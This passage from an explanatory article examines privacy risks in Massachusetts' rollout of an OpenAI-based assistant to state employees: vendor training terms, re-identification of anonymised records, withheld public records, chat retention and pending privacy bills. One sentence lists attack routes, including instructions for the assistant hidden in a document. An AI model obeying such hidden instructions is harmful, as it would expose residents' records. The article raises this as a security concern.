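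The rules on training also differ. In February 2026 the state published a draft contract for the same insurance work that would let vendors train models on MassHealth data. Vendors would have to return or destroy the data when the contract ended, but a model trained on it could still retain some of what it had learned, so the vendor might have to delete the model too. The final terms may be stricter.

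A fourth project, the Data Commons Collaborative, is unconnected to the assistant and would give researchers and companies data for AI development. The quasi-public agency behind it, the Massachusetts Technology Collaborative, planned to use artificial datasets that imitate real records without identifying anyone. Sharing realistic data without revealing identities is hard, as Latanya Sweeney, now a Harvard computer scientist, showed in the 1990s. The state had distributed the medical records of 135,000 state employees, retirees and relatives without their names or Social Security numbers. Sweeney compared them with a $20 copy of the Cambridge voter list and used date of birth, gender and zip code to identify the records of the governor, William Weld. In mid-2026 the project was under review, and the state had not said how it would prevent people from being identified this way.

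Like Massachusetts, other states have thin documentation. Advocates across the country see little evidence of safeguards around the AI that states are adding to benefit programmes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

The Shoestring appealed the decision to withhold the 31 entries. In February 2026 the state's supervisor of public records, Manza Arthur, ordered EOTSS to give her office the records for a private review, so that she could decide whether it had acted lawfully. EOTSS had ten business days to comply, and her office then had up to 15 to decide, so a ruling was due by early April. No ruling is publicly known, and The Shoestring's second article, published after mid-June, does not mention one. The state could have good reasons to withhold some details, such as passwords or security settings, but it is harder to see why it would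 need to withhold a tool's name and the kind of data it uses.

### The state's defence after the hacking incidents

In October 2026, state officials again told Jennifer Smith of CommonWealth Beacon that residents' data was safe with the assistant, but advocates still had concerns.

The promise about training does not protect data from hackers. They could trick an employee into revealing a password, hide instructions for the assistant in a document, or break into OpenAI's systems. The state has prepared for stolen passwords, since the RFQ required the assistant to work with the state's existing log-in system. The technology office can therefore shut out a compromised account centrally and require a second proof of identity. It has less control over an attack on OpenAI.

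In each case, the damage depends on how much data is there to steal. Suppose 1,000 employees each enter one resident's record every working day. If they delete nothing, the workspace will hold about 250,000 of these chats after a year. If chats were automatically deleted after 90 days, it would hold about 64,000, plus any deleted chats that OpenAI had not yet removed. The state could make this cut of roughly three-quarters by changing one setting, without predicting how an attacker would get in. It could also publish the setting without helping a hacker.

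### The privacy bills

The Senate passed the Massachusetts Data Privacy Act in the autumn of 2025. It would let residents see and delete their personal data and would ban the sale of sensitive information such as health and location data, CommonWealth Beacon reported. In June 2026 the House approved its own privacy protections, which would bar companies from collecting more data than their products and services need, according to GovTech's *Massachusetts House Approves Data Privacy Protections* (2026). The two chambers then had to agree on a single text, but lawmakers were still weighing data privacy legislation in October, and there appears to be no public report of a final agreement by early December. Like the AI safety bill, this one will expire if they do not finish by 5 January 2027.

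Even if the bill passes, it may do little for the tenant in the rental-assistance file. The published descriptions concern companies, and state privacy laws of this kind usually exempt government agencies and often exempt data that contractors handle for them. The final text would have to be checked for both exemptions, but for now the Fair Information Practices Act is the more relevant law.

Two other proposals would bind agencies directly. The FAIR Act, mainly a bill about employers' use of AI, would forbid state agencies to buy or use an "automated decision system" unless a law specifically authorised it. The state could argue that the assistant falls outside that ban because employees may not use it to decide who gets benefits. That argument would be harder to make if an agency built a custom agent that ranked applications or recommended denials. A separate Senate bill would require agencies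 to audit their AI tools for discrimination and would let people sue if the audits fell short.

As CommonWealth Beacon describes them, neither proposal would require a privacy impact assessment before an agency connects residents' records to an AI tool. The state could require one without a new law, because EOTSS wrote the AI policy and can amend it. EOTSS already has a spreadsheet with a field for the assessment's result.
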